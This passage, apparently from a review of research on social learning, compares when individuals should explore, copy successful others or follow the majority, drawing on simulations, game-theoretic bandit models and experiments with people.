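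*Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016) found a similar contrast between speed and final performance in a quite different task, simulating groups that searched for good solutions in a complex environment. Groups whose members copied the best performer they saw converged fastest, but those whose members looked at only three others and followed the majority ended up with by far the best solutions. The reason seems to be different. Copying the best performer led a whole group to a single solution, leaving little variety to build on, whereas in Yaman and colleagues' simulations the problem is that the best performer may have been lucky.

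### How likely is the top earner to be wrong?

Yaman and colleagues predict when success-based copying fails by calculating the probability that the highest payoff in the population comes from a worse option. If M individuals use the better of two options and N use the worse one, all N payoffs from the worse option lie below a value y with probability F(y)^N, where F(y) is the probability that a single one does. Averaging F(y)^N over the possible values of the highest payoff among the M users of the better option gives the probability that the top earner uses the better option. The measure of uncertainty is 1 minus this probability.

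Across simulations with different payoff distributions, the measure correlated at 0.98 with the margin by which conformists outperformed success-based copiers at the end. The margin became clear once the measure exceeded roughly 0.1 to 0.2. A strong correlation is expected because the measure nearly describes how a success-based copier goes wrong. The measure is still useful because it is a single number that predicts the result without running the simulation.

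In an example with simpler payoffs, how often success-based copiers choose the poor option depends heavily on how many individuals use each option. The good option pays 1 with probability 0.3 and the poor one pays 1 with probability 0.1. Otherwise both pay nothing. There are now several top earners, so each success-based copier copies a randomly chosen winner. If five individuals use the good option and 95 use the poor one, the good option has 1.5 winners on average and the poor one has 9.5, so copiers of winners choose the poor option about 86% of the time. Copying the majority also leads to the poor option in this case. Copiers of winners choose the poor option 25% of the time when each option has 50 users, and under 2% of the time when 95 individuals use the good option and five use the poor one.

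Copying a randomly chosen winner can get a population out of a bad situation, even when it leads to the wrong option 86% of the time. When 5% of a large population use the good option, they make up 14% of the winners, so if everybody copies a winner, the share using the good option rises to 14%. Further rounds raise it to 32%, 59% and 81%. If everybody followed the majority instead, the good option would vanish after one round. Once nearly everyone uses the good option, following the majority always leads to it, while copying winners still leads a few individuals away from it every round.

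Baldini (2012), in *Success-biased social learning*, found the same weakness in a mathematical model. Preferring successful sources inherently favours rare options, so it does worse than copying at random when the best option is common and payoffs are at least mildly noisy. This happens in the noisy simulation: when 5% of individuals use the worse option, the top earner is one of them in about a third of rounds. The example above is too mild to show the effect, since a random source would be wrong 5% of the time and a random winner less than 2%.

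Population size also matters. In a population of 5,000 with the same two options, even if only 50 individuals used the worse option, the top earner would be one of them 95% of the time. Takahashi and Ihara described this problem with copying the best of many sources, and here the sample is the whole population.

Other researchers define uncertainty without reference to the number of users. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* uses *payoff ambiguity*, which is high when the options' average payoffs are close together compared with how much payoffs vary. It cites theoretical and experimental work in which higher ambiguity made individuals rely more on others. That finding is about whether to copy, while Yaman and colleagues' measure is about whom to copy, and for that it matters which option is noisy. Noise in the worse option raises the chance that the top earner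 is wrong. Noise in the better option normally lowers it, because that option's users then get more of the extreme payoffs. (The paper's text describes these two effects the other way round, which contradicts its own formula.)

The noisy simulation is a hard test for success-based copying because only the worse option is noisy. If the better option had a standard deviation of 0.5 and the worse one 0.05, a success-based copier would almost always choose correctly, even with 95 of 100 individuals using the worse option. Success-based copying has much more trouble with risky options that are worse on average than with risky options that are better.

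### The switching rule

Yaman and colleagues' main switching rule starts every individual off as an explorer. In each round, the individual looks at what everyone chose and earned, and works out three yes-or-no signals:

- *Change:* has the average payoff of the best-looking option moved by more than 0.15 compared with an earlier round?
- *Conformity:* is the option with the highest average payoff also the most common one?
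- *Uncertainty:* is the chance that the top earner is on a worse option greater than 0.1?

If the individual detects a change, it explores. Otherwise, it decides as follows.

| | Most common option has the highest average | Most common option does not |
|---|---|---|
| Low uncertainty | Copy the majority | Copy the top earner |
| High uncertainty | Copy the majority | Explore |

After a reversal, everyone starts exploring again. Soon some individuals are using the newly better option while most still use the old one. If payoffs are not noisy, the rest copy the top earner and the population switches almost at once. Individuals facing noisy payoffs keep exploring until most have found the better option for themselves. In both cases, they then copy the majority and stop exploring.

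The uncertainty signal matters only while the majority is wrong, when it determines how a population switches to the new option.

Yaman and colleagues measure exploration cost as the expected number of random choices, which they calculate by adding up the number of explorers in each round and multiplying by the exploration rate. If 100 individuals explore throughout 400 rounds, the cost is 4,000. If they explore in only 40 rounds, it is 400. The difference in payoff is smaller than it sounds. With average payoffs of 1 and 0.4, somebody who knows the better option loses 0.3 on average by choosing at random, so 4,000 random choices lose 1,200 out of a possible 40,000, or 3%. The measure also leaves out any cost of watching other individuals.

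### Thirteen rules compared

The researchers compared 13 controllers, or rules for choosing between exploring, success-based copying and conformity. These included the main controller and two simpler versions of it. The first detects changes and conforms when the majority is on the best-looking option, but ignores uncertainty. The second detects changes and copies the top earner when uncertainty is low, but never conforms.

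Two others came from simulated evolution. The first used the same three signals, but evolution determined which of three actions followed each of the eight possible combinations of signals, giving 3⁸ = 6,561 possible policies. The best of ten evolutionary runs produced the hand-designed policy, but with a lower threshold for uncertainty (0.05). The second was a small neural network that took each option's average payoff, standard deviation and number of users as input and chose one of the three actions.

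Three controllers learned from rewards which action worked best, treating the choice between exploring and copying as a separate bandit problem. One of these also used the three signals. The last five controllers ignored conditions. One always explored, and the others picked among the actions with fixed probabilities, for example conforming 95% of the time and exploring 5%.

The main test environments had either two or five changes, combined with low or high uncertainty. Another had between 10 and 30 changes at random, and in the last one payoffs rose and fell gradually. In all but the last environment, the hand-designed rule and its evolved counterpart generally combined the highest payoffs with the lowest exploration cost, and did not differ significantly from each other. The controller that always explored had about three times the exploration cost of the next highest. In noisy environments,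 controllers that copied the majority generally beat those that copied the successful.

Evolution found the same policy, which is good evidence for the decision table, given the three signals and the three actions. The result doesn't test whether those are the right signals and actions, because evolution could not add others.

In simulations by Schultner and colleagues, individuals learn from rewards how much weight to give to social cues, rather than choosing from a preset list of strategies. They inherit no strategy and start out knowing nothing about the environment or which cues are useful. The researchers put the same learning process into four kinds of environment (changing over time, varying from place to place, dangerous, and competitive) to see which copying rules would emerge. If this learning can produce different rules in different conditions, an individual may not need a separate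 mechanism for switching between them.

### The contest

A rule that suits a whole population can still lose to free-riders, so Yaman and colleagues also let the controllers compete. They began with 5,000 individuals, each randomly assigned one of the 13 controllers, and repeated every simulation 112 times. After each round, individuals reproduced in proportion to their payoffs, and 0.5% of them received a new random controller.

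Seven controllers increased their share in low-uncertainty environments, but only four did in high-uncertainty ones. The four most successful overall were the hand-designed rule, its evolved counterpart, the simpler version that ignored uncertainty, and the reward learner that used the three signals. Individuals with these controllers also tended to survive longer, especially where uncertainty was high.

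Two of these four winners have the same decision table, so the four are not all distinct. The version without the uncertainty signal also succeeded, although it never copies the top earner and just explores until the majority is on the option that looks best. The uncertainty signal is a good predictor of when success-based copying will fail, but it therefore seems to add little to a controller that can copy the majority.

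### Changes too slow to notice

The hand-designed rule and its simpler versions did poorly in the environment with gradual change. They react only when the average payoff has moved by more than 0.15 since the earlier round they use for comparison. If an option's average payoff falls steadily by 0.6 over 100 rounds, an individual that compares it with the average ten rounds earlier sees a drop of 0.06 and carries on as before.

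The other signals do not help. Once everybody follows the majority, nobody uses the other option, so it has no current average. The majority's option then looks best by default, and everybody keeps copying it. The change signal would also miss a sudden improvement in the unused option if the payoff of the majority's option stayed the same. A few permanent explorers would solve both problems, but they would bring back some of the cost the rule is designed to avoid.

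The neural network performed well under gradual change, although it had evolved under different conditions. It had no separate test for change and computed its action directly from averages, standard deviations and numbers of users.

The switching rules that failed by themselves did well in the mixed contest, even under gradual change, because other controllers there continued to explore and the switchers could use what they found, as Yaman and colleagues explain. This is another case of free-riding and resembles the 2010 tournament, where the winning strategies were poor ones for a whole population to adopt. A controller's success in the contest is therefore weak evidence that a population would do well using it.

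### Why not take the best average?

To check whether the majority is on the best-looking option, an individual has to know which option has the highest average payoff, so it could simply choose that option. This would lead to the same choice as conforming when the majority is right, and would otherwise let the individual switch immediately, without exploring or copying a top earner who may have been lucky.

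None of the 13 controllers does this. The neural network receives the averages but can only choose among exploring, copying the top earner and copying the majority. The paper therefore does not test the most obvious use of the information its agents receive.

*Two success-biased social learning strategies* (Baldini, 2013) compares copying the option with the highest average payoff in a sample ("Compare Means") with copying the single most successful individual ("Imitate the Best"). Both can do worse than copying at random. Imitate the Best does worst when poor options sometimes give very high payoffs. Compare Means does worst when the best option is usually common, because only a few individuals then use the other options, and an average over a few payoffs can easily be too high.

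The earlier options, which yield a reward of 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, show both the strength and the weakness of averages. The table gives the chance that a copier who sees all 100 individuals ends up with the good option.

| Users of the good and the poor option | Random source | Random winner | Majority | Best average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 95 | 5% | 14% | 0% | 83% |
| 50 and 50 | 50% | 75% | tie | 99% |
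| 95 and 5 | 95% | 98% | 100% | 91% |

Choosing the option with the best average is far better than the other rules while the good option is rare, and slightly worse than copying a random source once it is common. The later disadvantage comes from small numbers of users, so it isn't a general reason to switch from using averages to conforming. In a population of 5,000 with the same proportions, at least 250 individuals would use each option, and the best average would practically never be wrong. The options in the noisy simulation are even easier to tell apart, so with just five users of the better option and 95 of the worse one, the better option has the higher average virtually every time.

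Averages cannot completely replace exploration. If everybody takes the option with the best average, the other option soon has no users and its average goes out of date, so some individuals would have to keep trying it. A fair comparison would therefore test the switching rule against a population in which a few individuals always explore and the rest take the option with the best average.

The best-average rule is also plausible for real animals. *Immigrant birds learn from socially observed differences in payoffs* uses a statistical model in which a bird's sensitivity to payoffs depends on the average reward it has seen others get from each option.

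One reason to prefer conformity is that a conformist can ignore payoffs. The switching rule loses this advantage because individuals must check everyone's payoffs before conforming. Schlag's proportional imitation rule, by contrast, requires observing just one other individual.

In the simulations, individuals can see everyone's choices and payoffs at no cost. Yaman and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and argue that people in particular can judge what others know and how well they perform. They also describe their rule as an "optimal" strategy that resolves uncertainty with minimal exploration cost. The results support the narrower claim that switching beats both always using the same rule and mixing rules without regard to conditions, if individuals can observe the whole population and changes are abrupt. Whether switching is still worthwhile when individuals see only a few others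 is a separate and arguably more important question, because averages are least reliable in small samples.

### When individuals perceive only part of what matters

Yaman and colleagues vary the environment and give every individual the same abilities. Taylor-Davies instead keeps the environment fixed and varies how much information individuals can take in, to see how this affects the value of copying. The study uses the mushroom foragers described earlier, whose health depends on what they eat.

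Each mushroom has between two and six features, such as whether the cap is red or has spots. The foragers don't know the rule that determines which mushrooms are edible. For example, the edible ones might be those with a red cap and no spots, whatever their other features. *Representational capacity* is the average number of features that a forager perceives at each encounter. If mushrooms have four features, a forager with a capacity of 2 perceives about half of the features each time, and not always the same ones. An explorer considers many possible rules. At each encounter, it acts as if one of them were true, choosing more plausible rules more often. If it eats the mushroom, it adjusts its beliefs based on the result.

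Low capacity makes exploring less effective, which should make copying more attractive, but the sources have the same low capacity, so they are also less useful to copy. To find out which effect is stronger, Taylor-Davies placed one copier and one additional explorer in a population of 100 explorers and compared how long the two survived. This first experiment used random copying, with 500 simulations for each combination of capacity and number of features. Copying helped most at intermediate capacity. It brought little or no benefit at very low capacity, where the sources perceived too little to be useful, and less benefit at high capacity, where foragers perceived enough to have little need to copy.

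In the study, some copiers eat or discard a mushroom as the source does. Others treat the source's opinion as evidence, update their own beliefs and then decide for themselves. At low capacity in simple environments, this second kind of copying was worse than not copying at all, because a wrong opinion affects later decisions as well as the current one.

When Taylor-Davies let the two types evolve over 10,000 rounds, starting with 200 explorers, selection again favoured copying most at intermediate capacity. In some conditions, selection now slightly disfavoured even those who copied actions. Taylor-Davies attributes this to the effect behind Rogers' paradox.

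The third experiment, with four features, compared copying rules. It started with equal numbers of explorers and unbiased copiers, who choose a source at random. Mutation introduced conformists, who follow the majority, and copiers of the fittest, who follow whoever has the most health. Copying the fittest did better than conformity at low capacity but worse at high capacity.

Conformity strengthens whatever tendency the population already has. Suppose each of 199 foragers judges a certain mushroom correctly with probability 0.55, independently of the others. The majority is then right about 92% of the time. If the probability is 0.45, the majority is right only about 8% of the time, while a randomly chosen forager is right 45% of the time. This fits the finding that at very low capacity, a random source was more likely to be right than the majority. Taylor-Davies notes that this finding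 contradicts earlier work predicting that conformity should always beat random copying, but it is consistent with the side of the evolutionary dispute on conformity that stresses how common the right behaviour is.

Taylor-Davies attributes the advantage of copying the fittest at low capacity to luck. When foragers perceive little, a few have a lucky run of encounters and end up knowing much more than the rest. This looks harder to reconcile with Yaman and colleagues' simulations, in which luck makes the top earner a bad source.

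The difference comes from how each study measures success. Yaman and colleagues' copiers look at the payoff from a single round, which is a poor guide if payoffs are noisy. A forager's health builds up over many meals, so individual accidents tend to cancel out. In the foraging model, eating a given mushroom also has the same result every time, so a forager that was lucky in what it encountered may have learned more, which makes it worth copying. The two studies suggest that success-based copiers should judge a source by its record over a long period, provided that the environment hasn't changed in the meantime.

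In a final experiment, capacity could also evolve, and it rose steadily from an initial average of 0.2 features. Copiers of the fittest spread first, and conformists later overtook them. When copiers used others' opinions as evidence, explorers disappeared almost immediately, because these copiers still made their own decisions and so kept supplying information. When copiers only imitated actions, explorers declined much more slowly.

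The rule for which mushrooms are edible never changes during a simulation, so information can be wrong but not out of date. Learning remains necessary because newborn foragers start from scratch. The results therefore concern the danger of exploring and the quality of the sources, and do not show how a reversal of the rule would affect the choice between conformity and copying the fittest. The model also imposes no penalty for copying, however little a forager perceives. Taylor-Davies suspects that adding one would make copying less effective at low capacity and so narrow the range in which it is beneficial.

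## Game theory: when the sources are also deciding whether to explore

In most of the models so far, individuals inherit a way of learning or follow a fixed rule, but people can also look ahead. Somebody who expects the neighbours to test the mussels this week has a reason to wait, and the neighbours may be waiting for the same reason. Game theorists analyse such situations by looking for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by changing only their own strategy.

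### A one-round game

Suppose knowing which option is good is worth 1 to each of n players. Exploring costs 0.3 and always reveals the answer, which everyone then sees. The players decide once, at the same time, whether to explore or wait. A player who explores gets 0.7 whatever the others do. A player who waits gets 1 if at least one other player explores, and 0 otherwise.

If everybody else were sure to explore, each player would rather wait, and if everybody else were sure to wait, each would rather explore. In the symmetric equilibrium, all players therefore explore with the same probability x, which makes waiting exactly as good as exploring. This requires a 0.3 chance that none of the other players explores:

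(1 − x)^(n − 1) = 0.3.

| Players | Chance that each explores | Expected number of explorers | Chance that nobody explores | Average payoff | Average payoff if exactly one explores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 1.40 | 9% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 13% | 1.25 | 26% | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 1.2% | 1.21 | 30% | 0.70 | 0.997 |

In a larger group, more people could use the answer, but it is less likely that anyone will look for it. The average payoff stays at 0.7 because sometimes nobody explores and sometimes several players explore when one would have been enough.

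Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. *Fairness versus efficiency* shows that with two players, if the answer is worth a and exploring costs c, each explores with probability 1 − c/a and has an expected payoff of a − c. With n players, there are also n equilibria in which one player explores and the others wait. But *Heterogeneous groups overcome the diffusion of responsibility problem in social norm enforcement* points out that players who meet only once and cannot talk will find it hard to settle on one of these.

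The constant payoff of 0.7 resembles Rogers' result. In both cases, exploring has a fixed payoff, and free-riding increases until its payoff is no higher. But Rogers' copiers do worse as copying spreads because their information gets older. In the one-round game, the information is always fresh, but there may be none to copy because nobody explored.

The two also differ in how stable unequal payoffs are. If the players agree on one explorer, that player gets 0.7 and the others get 1. The explorer has no reason to stop, because nobody else would then explore and the payoff would be zero. In Rogers' model, a gap like this would disappear because the copiers, with their higher payoffs, would multiply.

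### A safe option and a risky one

Exploration usually takes time, and players can react to each other's results. *Strategic Experimentation* (Bolton and Harris, 1999) therefore extends the two-armed bandit to several players who face the same options and learn from each other's trials. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) analyses a version with simpler mathematics. One of its examples is a group of oil companies that can drill in an established field or explore a new one.

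The safe option yields a known payoff of s per unit of time. The risky option is either good for all players or bad for all players, and this never changes. A bad one yields nothing, while a good one yields occasional large payoffs, which arrive at rate λ and average g per unit of time, where g is greater than s. Players see what the others choose and earn, so they share a belief p, the probability that the risky option is good. This belief falls as long as players try the risky option without success. The first success proves that the option is good, and all players adopt it.

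For a numerical case, take a decade as the unit of time and let s = 1, g = 2 and λ = 1. Let the players discount the future at 10% a year, so that an extra payoff of 1 per decade forever is worth 1 today. Exploring then costs a player 1 − 2p per decade in expected payoff. It brings a first success at an expected rate of p per decade, and that success raises the player's payoff by 1 per decade forever. A lone player should explore as long as

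p > 1 − 2p,

and so stops when the belief falls to one-third.

If ten companies wanted to maximise their joint payoff, they would count the benefit of a success ten times, because all of them could use it. They would continue as long as 10p > 1 − 2p, until the belief fell to one-twelfth. In general, N cooperating players with discount rate r stop at

p = rs/((r + Nλ)(g − s) + rs).

Suppose the players start out thinking that the risky option is as likely to be good as bad. If they stop exploring when their probability that it is good falls to one-third, they miss a good option half the time, compared with 9% of the time if they stop at one-twelfth.

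### Why a group explores too little

Keller and colleagues look for *Markov* equilibria, in which players base their choices only on the current belief and not on who did what earlier. In the only symmetric Markov equilibrium, players stop exploring at the same belief as a lone player would, however many players there are. Ten companies acting in their own interest therefore also miss a good field half the time. Each company weighs the full cost of its exploration against its own benefit and ignores the benefit to the other nine.

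They also explore more slowly. At a belief of 0.4, a lone player would put all its effort into the risky option. According to Keller and colleagues' formula, two players would each put in 14% and ten players 1.5% each, so the ten together would explore about 15% as much as one player alone. The table shows the resulting payoffs at the same belief, where the safe option yields 1.

| | Belief at which exploration ends | Average payoff per player at a belief of 0.4 |
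|---|---|---|
| One player alone | 1/3 | 1.025 |
| Ten players, symmetric equilibrium | 1/3 | 1.027 |
| Ten players cooperating | 1/12 | 1.247 |

At this belief, free-riding cancels nearly all of the benefit of having nine other explorers. It does less harm when players are optimistic. Once the belief is above 0.5, the risky option has the higher expected payoff, so everyone uses it for that reason alone.

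Players can do somewhat better by taking turns, with one exploring while the others free-ride. Keller and colleagues find many equilibria like this, and the total payoff is higher when the players share the burden more equally. But if they change roles only a limited number of times, whoever explores last stops at one-third, as a lone player would. The group can explore almost as much as it should only if the turns keep getting shorter, so that nobody ever has a last turn. Even then it explores too slowly, because only one player at a time explores near the end.

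### The encouragement effect

Bolton and Harris also identified an effect in the opposite direction, which they call the *encouragement effect*. A player may explore more now because good results would lead others to explore, and that player could then use their results.

It requires that exploring now makes others more likely to explore later, and that the pioneer benefits when they do. The oil example fails the second requirement because only a success can revive the other companies' interest, and a success also settles the question, so the pioneer has nothing more to learn from them.

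Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, change this by letting a bad risky option succeed occasionally too, but less often than a good one. A success is then encouraging but not conclusive, so further trials by others are still valuable. In every Markov equilibrium of this model, at least one player keeps exploring at beliefs where a lone player would stop. Bolton and Harris had found the same in the symmetric equilibrium of their model, where payoffs fluctuate constantly and good and bad news arrives in small amounts.

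The effect also depends on discounting. In *Undiscounted Bandit Games* (2019), where players do not discount the future, they stop exploring at the same beliefs regardless of how many players there are. Adding players never makes each one explore more, and often makes each one explore less.

*Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) shows both effects in an example with five players. A lone player would stop exploring when their belief falls to 0.45. In the symmetric Markov equilibrium, the five players stop at 0.40, so they encourage each other a little. The best stopping point for the group would be 0.27, but free-riding makes them stop well before reaching it.

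### Threats

Players who remember what others did can punish free-riding. Hörner and colleagues consider groups in which everybody explores until somebody fails to, and then the others stop too, at least for a while. If players can react quickly enough and news arrives continuously, as in Bolton and Harris's model, this threat can bring the group arbitrarily close to the best possible outcome. The underexploration in that model therefore comes from the assumption of Markov strategies as well as from the information being public.

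In the oil example, the threat is much weaker. If no success arrives, the belief falls and the companies soon stop exploring anyway. If a success arrives, everyone knows the field is good, and no company would stay away just to punish another. At best, the ten companies can explore at full effort until the belief falls to one-third. This would raise the payoff at a belief of 0.4 from 1.03 to 1.09, but they would still miss a good field half the time.

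People might not use such threats. Hörner and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment in which participants took turns exploring and did not follow the best equilibrium.

### When payoffs are private

Copiers often see others' actions but not their payoffs. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2025) find in *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* that players explore at least as much when payoffs are private as when they are public, even though less information reaches the other players.

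In one model, two players take turns choosing between a safe and a risky option. A player who has had a success with the risky option keeps using it. If one player continues with the risky option, the other has reason to stay optimistic for longer, because the first may have succeeded. Each player also has a reason to continue after a failure, because stopping would reveal the failure and discourage the other from exploring.

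Suppose each trial of a risky option costs 1, a good option pays 10 with probability 0.2 per trial, and two players discount by 10% between their turns. If they start out thinking the option is equally likely to be good or bad, and every trial fails, they give up after five trials when payoffs are public, although seven would be best for the pair. Renault and colleagues prove that if payoffs are private and players do not randomise, the number of failed trials is at least the social optimum and at most twice that, so between seven and fourteen here. Hiding payoffs can correct underexploration, but it can also cause overexploration. It also makes persistence harder to interpret, because a source who sticks with an option may know that it works or may just want others to try it.

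### Copying in a restless bandit

The quality of the risky option never changes in these models, so information cannot go out of date and exploration eventually ends. *Nash Equilibrium of Social-Learning Agents in a Restless Multiarmed Bandit Game* (Nakayama, Hisakado and Mori, 2017) analyses a bandit with one good option that is replaced from time to time. Agents that know the good option use it, while the rest either search at random or try to copy an agent that knows it. Each agent chooses how often to copy, given how often the others do.

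In one example, one of ten agents, chosen at random, acts each turn. Searching succeeds with probability 0.3. Copying succeeds with probability 0.8 if at least one agent knows the good option, and never otherwise. After each turn there is a 2% chance that another option becomes the good one and everybody has to start again.

According to the paper's formulas, agents in the only Nash equilibrium copy in 71% of their attempts and know the good option 64% of the time. If they only searched, they would know it 60% of the time. The group would do best if agents copied in 48% of their attempts, and they would then know the good option 67% of the time. Agents copy too much because each ignores how its searching helps the others, but in this example they still get more than half of the possible gain over searching alone.

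If the agents must instead either always search or always copy, Rogers' result holds again. After a change, a pure copier can only wait, whereas an agent that uses both methods can help find the new option and copy it quickly once somebody else has found it. Agents also gain only if the group is large enough. In a group of two, each agent acts five times as often as in a group of ten, so the equivalent chance of a change after each turn is 10%. There is then so often nobody to copy that neither agent copies in equilibrium.

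The agents in Nakayama and colleagues' model look ahead only when choosing a copying probability that is best on average. They cannot search more just after a change, so the model leaves out the kind of timing that helped the best strategies in the 2010 tournament.

### Free-riding on a learning algorithm

Computer scientists ask how much a free rider can save when somebody else explores regardless. They measure a learner's loss by its *regret*, the difference between what it would have earned by always using the best option and what it actually earns. Even with a good algorithm, regret grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so each doubling of the rounds adds about the same amount. Regret keeps growing because a learner on its own can never be quite sure whether an option with poor results was just unlucky, so it has to try that option again now and then.

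Jung, Kannan and Lutz (2018), in *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding*, show that a free rider can avoid this growth and keep its total regret below a fixed limit, however long it plays. It can do this in two ways, which require different information and different sources.

A free rider who sees the source's payoffs can work out each option's average and use the best. This works if the source has tried every option often enough, even if the source doesn't make good use of what it learns. If the source has tried some option too rarely, the free rider can do the missing trials itself.

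A free rider who sees only choices can copy the option that the source has used most often. This rule ignores the source's occasional experiments and fails only if the source has used the best option in no more than half of all rounds. The source must therefore be reliably good, and a low average regret is not enough. Jung and colleagues construct a source that occasionally "gives up" and spends a very long time using the option that looks worst. These lapses are rare enough to keep the source's average regret low, but the copier repeats them and its own regret keeps growing, which would not happen if it could see the payoffs.

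Both methods work only if the same option is best for everybody. If tastes differ, as with restaurants, the free rider may need to know both what the others like and how satisfied they were. A newcomer who sees only that a diner always orders the spiciest dish can't tell whether the diner loves it or just can't taste much.

The sources here explore in the same way whether or not anyone is watching, so they are not players in a game. The results show how much can be gained by free-riding, and therefore how tempted sources would be to do it if they could. If an organiser decides who tries what, it can share out the burden of exploration instead. *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (2021) uses John Nash's theory of bargaining to define a fair division.

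### An explorer or a reliable performer?

These results suggest that the best source depends on what the copier can see and how the copier plans to use it. Suppose two sources both know which of the two options in Yaman and colleagues' simulations is better. The options have average payoffs of 1 and 0.4. One source chooses at random 10% of the time and the other 40%.

Someone who repeats a source's every choice earns 0.97 on average by copying the steadier source and 0.88 by copying the more exploratory one. But someone who watches the payoffs and then decides independently needs about 400 rounds to see the steadier source try the worse option 20 times, compared with 100 rounds for the more exploratory source. If the worse option has since become the better one, the more exploratory source will also reveal this sooner.

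An observer can learn from a source's exploration without ever seeing a payoff. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) estimates how good each option is from a source's choices alone. A source that always uses the best option reveals nothing about how bad the others are. One that is still learning drops a very poor option quickly but keeps returning to one that is nearly as good as the best, so the pattern of its choices reveals the difference. With two options, the smallest achievable error is inversely proportional to the square root of the source's regret (the reward it loses by not always choosing the best option), so halving the observer's error requires about four times as much regret.

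This works only if the source responds to what it finds. Guo and colleagues point out that a source that explores at random for a fixed time and then commits to one option reveals almost nothing about the size of the differences, however long it explores. The observer also needs to know roughly how the source learns.

Copying a source's most common choice seems a good compromise if payoffs never change, as Jung and colleagues' guarantee assumes, because an exploratory source's random choices then do no harm. But suppose a source uses one option in 950 of 1,000 rounds, then payoffs reverse and it uses the other option 95% of the time. The new option takes another 1,000 rounds to become the source's most common choice overall. When payoffs change often, the copier should therefore count only recent choices, although it will then copy more of the source's experiments.

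Morishita and Suzuki (2026), in *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making*, describe the same choice between informative and reliable sources, and report that people tend to prefer the reliable ones. A forward-looking copier would also consider that an exploratory source who can watch them may, like the copier, start waiting for somebody else to explore. The safest source to free-ride on is therefore one who cannot see what the copier finds.

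## Experiments with people: how much they copy, and whom

If people look ahead, they should leave some of the exploring to others whose findings they can see. Kameda and Nakanishi tested this with 300 students at Hokkaido University, who played a computer game called "Where is the rabbit?"

### Paying to search

In each of 60 rounds, players guessed which of two nests a rabbit was in and earned 30 yen if they were right. The rabbit switched nests in 20% of rounds, and players never found out for certain where it had been. They could use a "rabbit-search machine" to get a noisy hint. Someone who relied on the machine alone would be right about 67% of the time. The machine was free for some players and cost others 15 yen per use. Some people played alone. The rest played in groups of six and saw, for free, what three randomly chosen members had guessed in the previous round.

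| | Correct guesses out of 60 | Earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Free search, alone | 40.4 | 1,211 yen |
| Free search, in groups | 42.1 | 1,264 yen |
| Paid search, alone | 37.2 | 841 yen |
| Paid search, in groups | 36.4 | 878 yen |

When searching cost money, people in groups searched less than people on their own, and the gap widened as the game went on. Their earnings and correct guesses imply that each person paid for about 14 searches in groups and 18 alone. Over time the groups became more alike in how much they searched. Within a group, members tended to divide into searchers and free-riders instead of all searching occasionally.

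The groups earned more than people did without copying, whereas Rogers' result would lead us to expect equal earnings. The difference is statistically significant when the free and paid conditions are combined. With paid search, the groups were no more accurate, so their whole gain came from buying fewer searches. Kameda and Nakanishi point out that people who search can still follow others when the hint is weak, whereas Rogers' explorers ignore everybody else. In their simulations, the advantage of copying disappears if searching is perfectly accurate, as it is in Rogers' model.

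The price of the machine complicates this conclusion. Pure guessing earns 900 yen on average over 60 rounds, more than people earned in either of the paid conditions. A hint raises the chance of being right from 50% to 67%, but it becomes less useful as the rabbit moves. Even if a lone player keeps using it in later rounds, it is worth only about 13 yen, less than the 15 it costs. A search can be worthwhile for the group if others copy the searcher's guess, but the searcher still pays the whole cost. People playing alone therefore searched too much, and people in groups did so less often.

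Group members also had a better chance of noticing the mistake. Every five rounds, they saw what all six members had earned so far, while people playing alone saw only their own earnings. Groups also got the first search free. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of copying guesses from the benefit of seeing that people who rarely searched were doing well.

### When the best option differs from person to person

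In *Humans flexibly integrate social information despite interindividual differences in reward*, Witt, Toyokawa and colleagues studied copying between people whose rewards are similar but not identical. Online participants in groups of four each explored their own grid of 121 squares, described to them as alien oceans where they could collect salt. Neighbouring squares gave similar amounts. The four grids had a correlation of about 0.6 with one another, so a good area for one person was usually good for the others, but the best square differed. Each person made 14 choices per round and could see the others' choices and how much salt they collected.

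In a preregistered experiment with 132 people, participants could see the other group members in only half of the rounds, and they earned more in those rounds. After someone else found a high payoff, participants became more likely to choose the same square, and the increase was even larger for squares right next to it. The model that best described their choices treats other people's payoffs like the learner's own, but as noisier measurements. When the researchers reduced the correlation between grids to 0.1 in another experiment, a model that ignores other people fitted best.

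All the models add a bonus to the value of squares the person knows little about, and a larger bonus means more exploration driven by uncertainty. The bonus was smaller in group rounds than in solo rounds, and among people in groups it was smallest for those who relied most on others. Copying thus seems to replace some exploration. The difference between group and solo rounds was modest, though, and was estimated by fitting models rather than by counting exploratory choices. Simulations based on the participants' estimated parameters indicate that they would have earned more by exploring less, even when alone. Seeing others' results may therefore have reduced wasteful exploration, much as in the rabbit game. Seeing a teammate settle on a good area may also have prompted people to settle, and the experiment does not separate this effect from that of learning where the good squares are.

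People still made too little use of others' results. In the first experiment, with 128 people, the extra noise they assumed in others' payoffs was nearly four times the level that evolved in simulations of the same task. Participants who discounted others' results less earned more.

### Copying too little

Experiments often find that people underuse social information. A review cited in *Risk perception is unlikely to drive underuse of social information* (Cruz y Celis Peniche, 2026) documented 45 instances of this "social information waste" across five kinds of task.

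In one of these tasks, players design a virtual arrowhead. Mesoudi, Chang and colleagues (2015), in *Higher frequency of social learning in China than in the West*, gave this task to 292 students in Britain, Hong Kong and mainland China. The students set the arrowhead's height, width, thickness, shape and colour, and tested it on 30 "hunts" per season. On every hunt except the first, they could instead copy the design of one of five earlier players, whose total scores they could see. The only drawback of copying was that they could not also alter the design themselves on that hunt. The researchers' statistical model implies that in the first season British men copied on about 14% of hunts and British women on about 19%.

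In the second season, students who copied more scored higher in all the groups the researchers compared. But the students chose how much to copy, so frequent copiers may have differed in other ways. Copying also helps only if there is somebody worth copying. In the first season, copying more was not associated with higher scores among the Hong Kong students or the Chinese students in Britain. The best source available to them was no better than the average player who explored.

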